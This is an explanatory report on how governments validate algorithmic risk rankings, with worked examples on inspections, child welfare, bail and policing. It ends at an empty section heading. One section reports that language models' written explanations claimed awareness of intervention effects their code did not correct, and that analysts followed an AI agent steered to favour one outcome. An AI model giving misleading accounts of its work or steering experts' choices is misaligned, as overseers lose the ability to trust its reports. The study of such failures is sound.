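# Validating and overseeing algorithmic risk rankings in government decisions

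## What is a risk ranking, and how does it become a decision?

A risk ranking is a list of cases ordered by how likely or how serious a harmful outcome appears to be for each. A case can be a person, a household, a building, a factory, a stretch of water pipe or a street festival. The order is based on risk scores, which are numbers that represent the estimated chance or size of the harm in each case. Some agencies use the full order, and others sort the scores into categories such as low, medium and high. Officials use the result to choose which cases to inspect, search, detain, protect or fund, usually because they cannot attend to all of them.

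Federal law once required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect every domestic drug factory at least every two years. Over 25 years, the number of registered factories rose while the number of inspections fell. In its plan for a new approach, *Risk-Based Method for Prioritizing CGMP Inspections of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Sites*, the FDA admitted that it no longer had the resources to meet this requirement. It began ranking factories by risk in the 2005 fiscal year. In 2012, Congress dropped the two-year rule and told the FDA to inspect both domestic and foreign factories on a schedule based on risk.

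### From data to action

The FDA still uses this ranking. Its staff manual, *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018, revised in 2023 and updated in August 2025), covers every stage (CDER is the FDA's drug centre). Most government rankings go through much the same stages.

Someone first has to choose the outcome, which is the harm the score is about. The FDA chose poor drug quality that results from breaches of its manufacturing rules. Someone also has to decide what counts as a case. The FDA ranks manufacturing sites but excludes several types, including medical gas producers, which have their own selection process. A fire department has to decide whether to rank buildings or properties, since one property can hold several buildings and one building can span several properties.

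Next, the FDA gathers data on each site, including the time since its last inspection, its compliance record, recalls and other warning signs, how many patients its products reach, and the nature of those products (a sterile injection carries more inherent risk than many tablets). Staff look for discrepancies and send them back to whoever owns the data. The model then turns these risk factors into one score per site, which determines the site's rank.

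To decide how many sites to inspect, the agency needs both a ranking and a cut-off, which is the score or position above which it acts. The FDA bases the number of sites on how many its inspectors can visit.

FDA staff then check the list. They remove sites already facing enforcement after their last inspection and sites under an import alert, and they add every site that has never had a routine inspection, whatever its score. The inspectors' office can request further removals, but the office that runs the model investigates each request and agrees only for reasons such as a very recent inspection or an error in the FDA's information about the site. Much of this is rule-following, whereas human review in the fuller sense means that an official examines a single case and has the power to depart from the score. Such a departure is called an override.

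In the last stages, inspectors visit the sites, and the office that runs the model tracks the inspections and reports on them every quarter. Each year officials review the risk factors and their weights, partly by analyzing how the factors correlate with outcomes. Because a site's compliance history is itself a risk factor, this year's findings become part of next year's data. This loop can improve a ranking or entrench its mistakes. The manual describes the loop in some detail but contains no figure for how often the highest-ranked sites turn out to break the rules.

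### People, places and events

Rankings of people include those that score how likely it is that a defendant or prisoner will reoffend, that a benefit claim is fraudulent, that a traveller deserves a search at the border, or that a child is at risk of abuse. The consequences can affect a person's liberty, income or family, and the person can contest them. Rankings of places and assets cover buildings, factories, water pipes and land that may flood. A wrong score for a place or asset often wastes an inspector's afternoon, but it can also leave a dangerous building unvisited.

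Events form a third group. In the United States, the Special Event Assessment Rating helps officials decide how much security a parade, match or summit needs. According to *Special Event Assessment Rating (SEAR)*, from the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, it assigns a relative risk ranking to more than 90,000 events a year, based on threat, vulnerability and consequence. The levels run from 1, the highest, to 5. The Rhode Island Emergency Management Agency tells organisers that events at about level 3 or above may qualify for federal help, so the level acts as a cut-off. For the 2027 round, which took submissions from 3 August to 11 September 2026, the five co-chairs of an interagency working group make the final decision on every level, according to the *2027 NSEDC One Pager* (2026). With 90,000 events to decide on, they would have little time for each unless their staff did most of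 the reading. The ratings are also hard to test, because attacks on events are rare and the protection that a high level brings may prevent the attack that would have shown the rating to be right.

Agencies produce scores in three ways. The first is a fixed formula, in which people choose the factors and decide how much each one counts. The same inputs always give the same score. The FDA's model broadly works this way. Its factors rest on evidence the agency has collected, expert judgement, or both, and officials approve changes to the weights.

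With a machine-learning model, a computer uses past cases with known outcomes to work out how to combine the factors. The model can pick up patterns that no expert wrote down, but it needs many recorded outcomes, and it can change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a model that the Pittsburgh fire bureau used to choose commercial properties for inspection retrained itself regularly as new data came in. In April 2020 Carnegie Mellon University reported that 14 of the 45 building-related fire incidents since the first scores, or 31%, had occurred in properties that the model rated medium or high risk. Whether 31% is better than chance depends on what share of properties had those ratings. If a third of them did, chance alone would have produced about the same result.

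The newest way to produce a ranking is to give each case file to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, and ask for a rating or a written assessment. The model can use caseworkers' notes and inspection reports, which a formula cannot. But unless the agency trains it further, its ratings are not based on the agency's own records of how earlier cases turned out. It may also give a different answer when run again on the same file.

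### Ten thousand buildings

A hypothetical city has 10,000 buildings, and 300 of them have a serious fire hazard, such as a locked exit or dangerous wiring. Nobody knows which 300. The city's inspectors can visit 500 buildings a year.

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, here 300 in 10,000, or 3%. If the inspectors chose their 500 buildings at random, they would find about 15 of the hazards. Suppose the city instead ranks its buildings by risk, inspects the top 500 and finds 120 hazards.

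| | Serious hazard | No serious hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Not inspected | 180 | 9,320 | 9,500 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The 380 buildings that the inspectors visit for nothing are false positives: cases flagged although the outcome does not occur. The 180 hazardous buildings that they never visit are false negatives, cases not flagged although it does. So the ranking finds eight times as many hazards as a lottery would, and still more than three visits in four turn up nothing and most of the hazards stay where they are. All of these statements describe the same table, which is why a single flattering number for a ranking deserves some suspicion. (Precision, the share of flagged cases with the outcome, is 24%; recall, the share of cases with the outcome that the ranking flags, is 40%.)

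Some of the errors come from the number of visits rather than the quality of the score. If a perfect ranking put all 300 hazardous buildings at the top, inspectors making 500 visits would still go to 200 safe ones. If the city cut the number of visits to 250, inspectors using the same ranking would miss 50 hazardous buildings.

The real city would also see only the top row of the table, because it learns only about the 500 buildings it inspects. The 180 missed hazards stay out of its records until there is a fire. The FDA's rule that every new site gets an inspection regardless of score also helps here, because it yields findings about sites the model did not pick.

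### When capacity sets the cut-off

The city's cut-off is at position 500 because the city has enough inspectors for 500 visits, not because that position marks a level of danger. Building 501 may have almost exactly the same score as building 500, and an unchanged building can drop off the list if another building's score rises above its own. In practice, inspection capacity can fall far short of the number of sites. In 2017 about 5,063 drug factories were subject to routine FDA inspection and the agency carried out 1,453 such inspections, enough for fewer than three sites in ten, according to figures on JD Supra, a site for lawyers' commentary.

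*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) models this dependence formally. An agency has a fixed budget of B units, gives each case at most one, and serves everyone in the highest category before moving to the next. Suppose the budget runs out partway through a category of n cases, with A cases ranked above it. If the agency picks at random within that category, each case in it has a (B − A) / n chance of being served. All cases in higher categories are served, and none in lower categories are.

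Suppose the city rates 200 buildings high, 600 medium and 9,200 low. With 500 inspections, every high building gets a visit, each medium building has a 300 in 600 chance, or 50%, and the low buildings have none. If 100 extra buildings enter the high category, a medium building's chance falls to 200 in 600, or about 33%, though its own risk hasn't changed. Having fewer inspections also widens the relative gap between categories. With the original categories and only 250 inspections, high buildings are still certain of a visit, but a medium building's chance drops to about 8%, so high buildings go from twice as likely to be inspected as medium ones to twelve times as likely. Moon and Guha show that under this rule the relative gaps between groups of people can grow without limit as the budget shrinks.

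Their alternative gives each category a fixed share of the budget. If the city reserved 40% of its visits for high-rated buildings, 40% for medium and 20% for low, it would still visit all the high-rated buildings, along with a third of the medium ones and about one in a hundred of the low ones. An increase in the number of buildings in one category would then not reduce visits to the others. The city would use 100 visits on buildings that the model rates as low risk, which may be worthwhile if the model is wrong about some of them. The analysis is mathematical, with a simplified example from homelessness services, and it concerns goods that people want, such as housing. The same arithmetic applies to a queue for fraud investigations, although people would rather avoid being investigated.

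An agency can instead set the cut-off at a fixed score, for instance by acting on every case with an estimated risk above 10%. Similar cases then get similar treatment from one month to the next, but the workload varies, and few agencies have enough spare staff to handle the increases.

### A current example: child welfare

Governments are still extending these methods into new and sensitive work. On 28 May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the US health department, offered $6 million for state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies to try out predictive models. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) lists uses the agency wants to fund, including support for decisions on hotline calls, flags for high-risk cases during investigations, and risk scores that forecast maltreatment. Applicants must plan how they will set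 and evaluate thresholds, allow for overrides and recalibrate the model over time.

The federal bulletin OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) announced grants on 13 August for testing predictive analytics in child welfare. Eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation won grants from among 21 applications, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. The three-year pilots were expected to start on 30 September. Only a handful of child welfare agencies had adopted such tools by then, so ten more is a sizeable increase. Any state can also draw on open-ended federal funds that cover half of certain costs.

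In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families proposed using risk scores to identify both low-risk families who can safely stay out of the system and high-risk cases that need immediate attention. This requires two cut-offs on one ranking. At the upper one, the agency may urgently intervene with a family that did not need it (a false positive), and at the lower one it may send away the case of a child in danger (a false negative).

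### Accurate, useful, justified

Supporters and critics of such systems often argue past each other because they are answering different questions. One question is whether the score is accurate, which a table like the one above would show in the city's case.

The score improves decisions only if officials decide better with it than they would have without it. If experienced inspectors would have found 110 of the 300 hazards without the ranking, it has added 10, however well it compares with a lottery. If owners ignore the inspectors' orders, it has added nothing. The Administration for Children and Families compares models with existing practice when it argues that many manual risk assessment tools predict poorly and that professional judgement on its own is prone to error. This is a fair reason to run a trial, but it does not establish that children will be safer. A model can predict better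 than a questionnaire on old records and still change nothing, because caseworkers disregard it or have no help to offer the families it flags. For this reason Moon and Guha, following earlier scholars, want researchers to study these tools as policy interventions, under the conditions in which agencies use them.

ACF's head, Alex Adams, told StateScoop that the funded projects focus on "decision support, not decision making". This means a person still signs the decision, but it doesn't show whether the support is any good.

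A good score does not establish that using a ranking is lawful and justified. Since 2022, the statute behind the FDA's ranking has listed the compliance record of a factory's country or region among the risk factors, so a well-run factory can move up the list because of its neighbours. Few people would object, since the result is an inspection. In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal of the 2010s, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the scoring system counted dual nationality and low income against them (O'Sullivan, 2026, *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*). Both systems drew inferences about a case from the group it belonged to, but the Dutch system drew them about people, and the consequence was an accusation of fraud.

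O'Sullivan goes further and argues that a system with equal error rates across racial groups can still be wrong if its purpose is to put poor families under mass surveillance. His essay is an opinion piece with no measurements of its own, but this point does not depend on any. Accuracy still matters, because judging whether an intrusion is proportionate requires knowing how many people it will affect needlessly. A city council might well accept 380 needless fire inspections in return for finding 120 hazards, but refuse the same ratio for accusations of fraud.

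## Does the ranking predict the outcome the agency cares about?

The table of 10,000 buildings was based on the assumption that someone could identify the 300 with a serious fire hazard. Real agencies have to test their rankings against records, such as arrests, medical bills, inspection reports and calls to a hotline. A ranking can match those records closely and still put the wrong cases at the top, because the recorded event may differ from the harm the agency cares about, or because the agency's own earlier decisions may have shaped the record. There are remedies, but all of them have drawbacks.

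### Proxy outcomes

A proxy outcome is a recorded event that stands in for the outcome of interest, as an arrest stands in for a crime. Suppose two districts have 1,000 residents each, and in each district 100 people commit an offence this year. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, which gives 50 arrests in the first and 25 in the second. A model that assigns a 5% risk to residents of the first district and 2.5% to residents of the second matches the arrest rates exactly. But it makes the first district look twice as dangerous as the second, although the same share of residents offend in both, and no test against arrest records would reveal the mistake.

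Judges use risk scores when deciding on release before trial. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) points to research on racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that vary little by race. A model that appears to predict re-arrest accurately may therefore be quite inaccurate at predicting crime.

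The best-measured example is a commercial program that a large American hospital used to score patients for extra support, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital's system automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined the program using the scores, inputs and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at the hospital between 2013 and 2015, a level of access to a commercial product that outsiders rarely get.

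The developers had trained the program to predict next year's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Its cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and White patients, meaning that predicted and actual costs agreed. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, because they received less care, so accurate cost predictions were bound to understate how ill they were. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black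 patients below it, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An agency can look for this problem by ranking the same cases on several outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three new models, which predicted total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so a buyer who compared accuracy figures would have seen little difference between them. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the total-cost model.

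According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that combined cost and health. Chicago Booth reports that this version cut the bias by 86%, while the trade publication HealthExec reports 84%.

The choice of risk factors also matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this question using the same health-care case. In the example of the two districts, adding a person's address would improve the prediction of arrests, because police catch more offenders in one district, but it would worsen the prediction of offending.

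Sometimes the record is little more than an official's impression. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compares child welfare workers' risk forms with their written notes in about 2,000 older cases from Washington State. In 31.5% of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the workers had marked "no risk" on the form. Parents' cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. A model trained on such ratings would partly rank parents by how well they got on with the caseworker.

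### Selective labels

The city in the earlier example knows what its inspectors found in 500 buildings but not what they would have found in the other 9,500. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the known outcome of a case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. When a judge detains a defendant, no one can learn what that person would have done if released.

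Suppose 100 defendants have files that look identical. The judge sees them in court and detains the 60 who seem dangerous. Of the 40 who go free, 4 reoffend, so a model trained on the records assigns a 10% risk to everyone with such a file. If half of the detained defendants would also have reoffended, a court that relied on the model and released all 100 would see 34 reoffend instead of the 10 it expected. Testing the model on released defendants would not expose the error, because 10% is correct for them. Coston and colleagues describe this kind of test as common.

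The most direct remedy is to check some unflagged cases at random. Suppose the city makes 200 extra visits to buildings chosen at random from the 9,500. With 180 hazards among those 9,500, inspectors should find about four. Scaled up, four finds suggest 190 missed hazards and a recall of 39%, close to the true 40%. But because four is a small number, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 missed hazards to 480, so recall could be between 20% and 70%. With 1,000 random visits and 19 finds, the range for recall would narrow to roughly 30% to 52%, but that many visits is twice the number of inspections the city does in a year.

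Nearly all of those visits would uncover no hazards. They may still be justified, because they show how many hazards the ranking misses and take only an afternoon of a building owner's time. Random fraud investigations, however, put honest claimants under suspicion, and no court would release defendants at random to see who reoffends.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduces contraction, a method that uses differences in leniency between judges to test risk scores for bail. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70, and the court assigns cases at random, so both see similar people. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 with the highest risk scores, and compares how many of the remaining 70 reoffended with how many of the strict judge's 70 did. Every outcome in the comparison is known, so nobody has to guess what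 detained defendants would have done. The method requires comparable caseloads and some officials who are much more lenient than others. It also leaves out the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. Kleinberg and colleagues also compared human and algorithmic bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018).

Statistical adjustment needs no new inspections or releases. It usually gives extra weight to observed cases that resemble the unobserved ones. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of case had some chance of being observed. If judges never release defendants with a certain history, there are no observed cases like theirs to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard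 corrections often fail even when the files contain all the relevant information. They propose filling in some missing outcomes where experts consistently agree, which helps if the experts are right but repeats any error they share.

More recent work shows how little the data can settle. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when the official acted on information missing from the file, and a single answer only under assumptions close to the two above. An agency may well find this range too wide to be useful, but it would at least know what it has not established. The difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the evaluation data come from the decision system the agency hopes to improve.

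### Intervention effects

A high score often leads to help, and the help may prevent the predicted harm. The case then looks like a false alarm in the records. The outcome is on file but reflects what the agency did, which makes this a different problem from missing outcomes. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) therefore treats the two separately, and notes that both are harder to correct when past decisions depended on facts that nobody recorded.

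Suppose a child welfare hotline receives reports about two types of family. In the first type, 40% would be reported again within six months if the agency did nothing, but only 10% are reported again after an investigation and services. Workers have been investigating 80 of every 100 of these families, so the records contain 8 repeat reports from the 80 investigated and 8 from the other 20, an overall rate of 16%. Families of the second type are reported again 25% of the time whether or not anyone helps them. A model trained on the recorded outcomes ranks the second type as higher risk. If the agency follows that ranking, workers will stop investigating the families that benefit most from their help.

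The hotline worker needs to know the risk if nobody intervenes. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) writes this as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome Y without intervention for a case with recorded features X. The ordinary model instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under the agency's past mix of decisions.

Counterfactual estimation, which estimates what would have happened under a different decision, can recover the first quantity. The simplest version trains the model only on cases that received no intervention. In the example, 8 of the 20 uninvestigated families of the first type came back, which gives the correct 40%. Another version weights each case that received no intervention by one divided by the chance that a case like it would receive none.

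Both versions rely on the same assumptions as statistical adjustment for selective labels. If hotline workers left the 20 safest families alone because they heard something reassuring on the phone, the rate among those families will be too low, and analysts won't be able to tell from the database. Training on untreated cases also discards 80 of every 100 cases in this example. If analysts suspect that an important fact is missing, they can calculate how much it would have to matter to change the result and report a range.

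A randomised trial would avoid the guesswork, but it would mean withholding help from some families whom workers would normally investigate. Obermeyer and colleagues were in an easier position. Before using their health measures to judge the scores, they needed to rule out a large effect of the care programme on those measures, and they ran checks to do so. Event security ratings have the same problem, but neither a trial nor a large set of untreated cases is likely to be available for them.

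### Feedback

An early error can grow when an agency retrains a model on records that its own actions produced. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. A city has 100 patrols, and each patrol records one offence a year wherever it goes. By chance, the existing records contain 55 offences in North and 45 in South. Each year the city sends 80 patrols to the district with more recorded crime and 20 to the other.

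| | Recorded in North | Recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| After year 1 | 135 | 65 | 68% |
| After year 2 | 215 | 85 | 72% |
| After year 3 | 295 | 105 | 74% |

This forecast would appear to do very well in an annual test, because the model ranks North first and 80 of every 100 new offences are found there. A more cautious city might divide its patrols in proportion to past records, which would stop the gap from widening but keep the accidental 55–45 split permanently. Lum and Isaac described this kind of loop for drug policing in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), and Ensign and colleagues modelled it mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). The loop in the FDA's ranking of drug factories could work the same way, since a site inspected more often has more opportunities to build up a poor compliance record.

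In this example, dividing each district's recorded offences by its number of patrols fixes the problem. The districts are then equal, at one recorded offence per patrol. A real police force would need reliable logs of where its officers spent their time, and the calculation only suits offences that officers discover themselves.

Reports from residents depend less on patrols, though people who distrust the police may not call. Victim surveys can capture unreported crimes because they ask a random sample of residents what happened to them. They are expensive when a city wants figures for small districts, because each district needs its own large sample, and they miss offences such as drug possession that have no victim to interview. The city could also assign a few patrols at random each year, though some would go where they are less useful.

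### Questions to settle before building

Validity, as Coston and colleagues use the word, means that a model predicts what its designers think it predicts. They treat it as a precondition for judging fairness, since equal error rates on the wrong outcome prove little. Their paper outlines a set of questions for developers, managers, frontline staff and community members to answer together before an agency commits itself to a model. In plain terms, they are:

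- What decision will the score inform, and what would officials ask an oracle who knew the future?
- Which recorded outcomes are available, how do they differ from the oracle's answer, and for which groups is the difference largest?
- Do officials observe the outcome after every decision or only after some, and does the decision change it?
- What evidence connects each risk factor to the outcome?
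- How do the people, places and years in the data differ from those where the agency will use the model?
- What benefit does the agency expect, and is it worth the remaining mismatch?

Their child welfare example shows why the answers involve trade-offs. The agency can follow up every hotline report for repeat reports, so that outcome is never missing. But families of colour and poor families attract more repeat reports at the same level of real risk. Removal of a child from home is more serious and perhaps closer to actual harm, but the agency observes it only for families it investigates, so choosing removal to avoid a poor proxy introduces selective labels.

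An agency can partly check its scores by comparing them with an outcome that someone else records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses at its hotline, predicts a child's removal from home. Coston and colleagues describe later research that found children with higher scores were also at higher risk of hospital visits for injury. This is better evidence than agreement between two of the agency's own records, although hospitals do not see every injured child either.

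The researchers had only sketched the questions and had not yet tried them out with agencies. They prefer open questions to yes-or-no checklists, because checklists tend to be written on the assumption that the model will go ahead once every box is ticked.

### When a language model chooses the target

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write the code for a prediction model, and they may also leave the choice of what to predict to the language model. Zhang and Coston tested how well 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle intervention effects. For tasks in child welfare, health care and job training, they gave the models a task description, a data dictionary and ten example rows, and asked for a program that predicted an outcome for every person. They tried seven versions of the request, from a bare description to a full statement of the target, the assumptions and the method.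 They collected 9,240 responses and checked whether the code estimated risk without intervention.

With the bare description, the six models tested in August 2026 never did so in child welfare or health care, and did so in 20% of job-training responses. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 23% of responses in child welfare, 2% in health care and 78% in job training. The job-training data are well known among researchers who study cause and effect, so the right approach may have appeared in the models' training data.

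A few plain sentences about how the intervention affects outcomes and how officials would use the predictions made a large difference to whether the models wrote suitable code. With those sentences, the newer models did so in 448 of 450 responses, and the older models in a little over half. With the full statement, both groups did so in 99% to 100% of responses.

The written explanations were a poor guide to the code. In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses to the bare request, the text acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not correct for this. Most of these responses warned the reader about the problem, but a manager who read only the explanation might mistake the warning for a solution. Even when the models were told to train on untreated cases, only 21% of the newer models' responses and 2% of the older models' responses stated an assumption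 behind this method.

The study's child welfare and health records were synthetic, another language model graded most of the responses, and nobody ran the code. The grader agreed with a human author on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models on the main question, so misgrading is unlikely to explain the results. The study also covers only one way of predicting the wrong outcome. In health care, code that passed the test still predicted cost, which has the problems that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Analysts may not choose a better outcome themselves. In an Anthropic experiment that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been instructed, at random, to favour.

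### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics doubt that better targets and data can fix these systems. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that the same harms and limitations recur across applications. For example, the recorded target may not match what people care about, and predicting an outcome is different from knowing what would improve it. In their view, developers should therefore have to justify each system, rather than leaving critics to prove that it does harm.

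Officials make predictions too. A judge who denies bail is predicting what the defendant would do if released, usually without recording the prediction, and never finds out whether it was right. Without the score, officials would still make these predictions, but they would be harder to examine. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research going back to 1954 in which statistical formulas predicted better than people did. They add that human decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can observe, so the selective labels problem may affect part of that evidence too. A formula can also predict arrests better than officials do while both predict crime poorly.

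The reply is strongest where officials have to sort cases anyway, such as at a hotline that gets more reports than its investigators can handle. A fair comparison in that setting tests the score against the workers' current judgement, using an outcome that neither the score nor the workers can influence. The reply is much weaker where an agency could inspect every site on a fixed schedule or offer a service to everyone who asks, because the agency then doesn't need to make predictions about individual cases.

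## How is its accuracy measured before use?

Once an agency has an outcome it trusts, it can measure how well a ranking predicts that outcome. The table shows the five usual measures, applied to the city whose inspectors visit the top 500 of 10,000 buildings and find 120 of the 300 serious hazards. For simplicity, suppose the city's model gives each of the top 500 buildings a score of 24% and each of the rest 1.9%.

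| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | City's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Flagged cases with the outcome ÷ all flagged cases | How often does the agency find the harm when it acts? | 120 ÷ 500 = 24% |
| Recall | Flagged cases with the outcome ÷ all cases with the outcome | How much of the harm does the agency reach? | 120 ÷ 300 = 40% |
| AUC | P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀) | How often does a case with the outcome outrank a case without it? | 0.68 |
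| Calibration | Among cases scored p, the share with the outcome equals p | Can officials take the percentages literally? | Yes, by construction |
| Brier score | Average of (p − y)² over all cases | How far are the predicted risks from what happened? | 0.027 |

In the AUC formula, s₁ is the score of a randomly chosen case with the outcome, s₀ is the score of a randomly chosen case without it, and ties count as half. In the Brier score, p is the predicted risk, and y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better.

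Precision is estimated from a limited number of visits, so it has a margin of error. With 120 finds in 500 visits, precision is 24%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 28%. Dividing precision by the base rate (24% ÷ 3%) gives the eightfold gain over choosing visits by lottery.

AUC and calibration are independent. If the city halved every score, the order of the buildings and the AUC would stay the same, but every percentage would be wrong. If it gave every building a score of 3%, the scores would be calibrated, but the AUC would be 0.5 and the scores wouldn't help the city choose where to go.

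The Brier score reflects both qualities, but it is hard to interpret when the outcome is rare. Predicting a 3% risk for every building gives a Brier score of 0.0291. The city's model gives 0.0268, an improvement of only 8%, despite the eightfold gain in hazards found. A Brier score therefore means little without the score for a constant forecast of the base rate, which is b × (1 − b) for a base rate of b.

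Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a ranking classifies correctly, is an even worse measure. The city's ranking classifies 9,440 of 10,000 buildings correctly, or 94.4%. A city that inspected nothing and declared every building safe would classify 97% correctly. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS was 89% accurate at predicting re-arrest for violent crime in a set of 1,000 Florida cases. Police re-arrested only 11% of those defendants for violent crime, so predicting that none would be re-arrested for it is equally accurate.

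### A high AUC with poor precision

Unlike AUC, precision depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose the city had 30 hazardous buildings instead of 300, and its ranking still flagged 40% of them and 3.9% of the safe ones. The AUC would stay at 0.68, but inspectors would find 12 hazards in about 400 visits, so precision would fall from 24% to 3%.

A hospital study shows the same thing with real people. The SaFETy score uses four questions to estimate a young adult's risk of firearm violence over the next year. HealthDay's *SaFETy Score in ED Predicts 12-Month Risk for Firearm Violence* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.78 among 1,122 emergency patients aged 18 to 24, with a base rate of 6.5%. The cut-off that the researchers identified as optimal on the AUC curve, any score above zero, flagged 83.1% of the patients who were later involved in firearm violence and 37.6% of those who were not, for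 a precision of about 13%. The highest precision at any cut-off was 31.6%, which means about two in three flagged patients were not involved in firearm violence that year.

Security screening is the extreme case. Suppose 100,000 travellers cross a border, 10 of them are targets, and a ranking flags 90% of the targets and 1% of everyone else.

| | Target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
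| Not flagged | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The precision is 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%, although the flag's AUC is about 0.95 and its accuracy is 99%. To reach a precision of even 50% with the same recall, the system could flag no more than nine innocent travellers in the 100,000. No realistic cut-off achieves that. The same arithmetic applies to passenger-data screening in Europe.

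The flag is still informative, since a flagged traveller is about 89 times as likely to be a target as a random one. Whether that justifies acting depends on what happens to flagged travellers. It may be acceptable to check the passports of 1,000 innocent people a second time, but not to hold them in a cell overnight. The agency should also check how the 90% recall was estimated. If the estimate comes from catching nine of ten known targets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%.

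### Illinois and the 90% scores

In December 2017 the Illinois child welfare department announced that it was dropping Rapid Safety Feedback, a program that scored children from 1 to 100 after someone reported suspected abuse to the state hotline. The nonprofit Eckerd Connects had created the program and ran it with a commercial partner, Mindshare Technology. According to the Chronicle of Social Change, a *Chicago Tribune* investigation found that 4,100 children, about 2% of those assessed, had received a "90 percent or greater probability of death or injury". The forecast covered the next two years, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017).

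If those scores had been calibrated, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury within two years. Illinois's death rate from maltreatment in 2016 was 2.16 per 100,000 children, according to Capitol Fax's *DCFS study reveals huge systemic problems* (2019). In a state with just under three million children, that is roughly 60 deaths a year, or 120 over two years at that rate. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the comparison is rough. But even if all of those deaths had been among the 4,100, the forecast would have been right only if there were also nearly 30 serious injuries for each death.

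Eckerd Connects replied that the scores showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death and severe harm, and had never represented the chance that harm would follow. It said the wording on the department's portal was confusing and that it had corrected it. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help the caseworkers who read the screen. A similarity score may rank children sensibly, but showing it as a percentage makes it a claim about the chance of harm, which anyone can check against the number of children who are harmed.

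An agency can easily check whether predicted risks are accurate on average by adding them up and comparing the total with the number of events. *Bridging assessment and treatment for repeat suicidality in prisons* (2025) reports such a test on data not used to build the model, with 84.8 predicted events against 78 observed, so the predicted risks were close to the truth on average. The model ranks people only modestly well, and less well than many tools, with a c-index (a form of AUC for outcomes that unfold over time) of 0.66.

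It is harder to say whether the Illinois program also ranked children badly. According to the Associated Press (2017), the department's director said that it "didn't seem to be predicting much". Several children who died had not received high scores, though some deaths will occur in the lower-risk groups even under a good ranking, because most children are in those groups. A fair assessment would need the recall, which is the share of all deaths and serious injuries that fell among the flagged children. The data were also poor. The Tribune found data entry errors in two of the fatal cases and missing links between siblings' investigations, and Eckerd said that accurate data would have changed the results. Testing a model on clean historical files does not show how accurate it will be on files like these.

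### From held-out data to a silent trial

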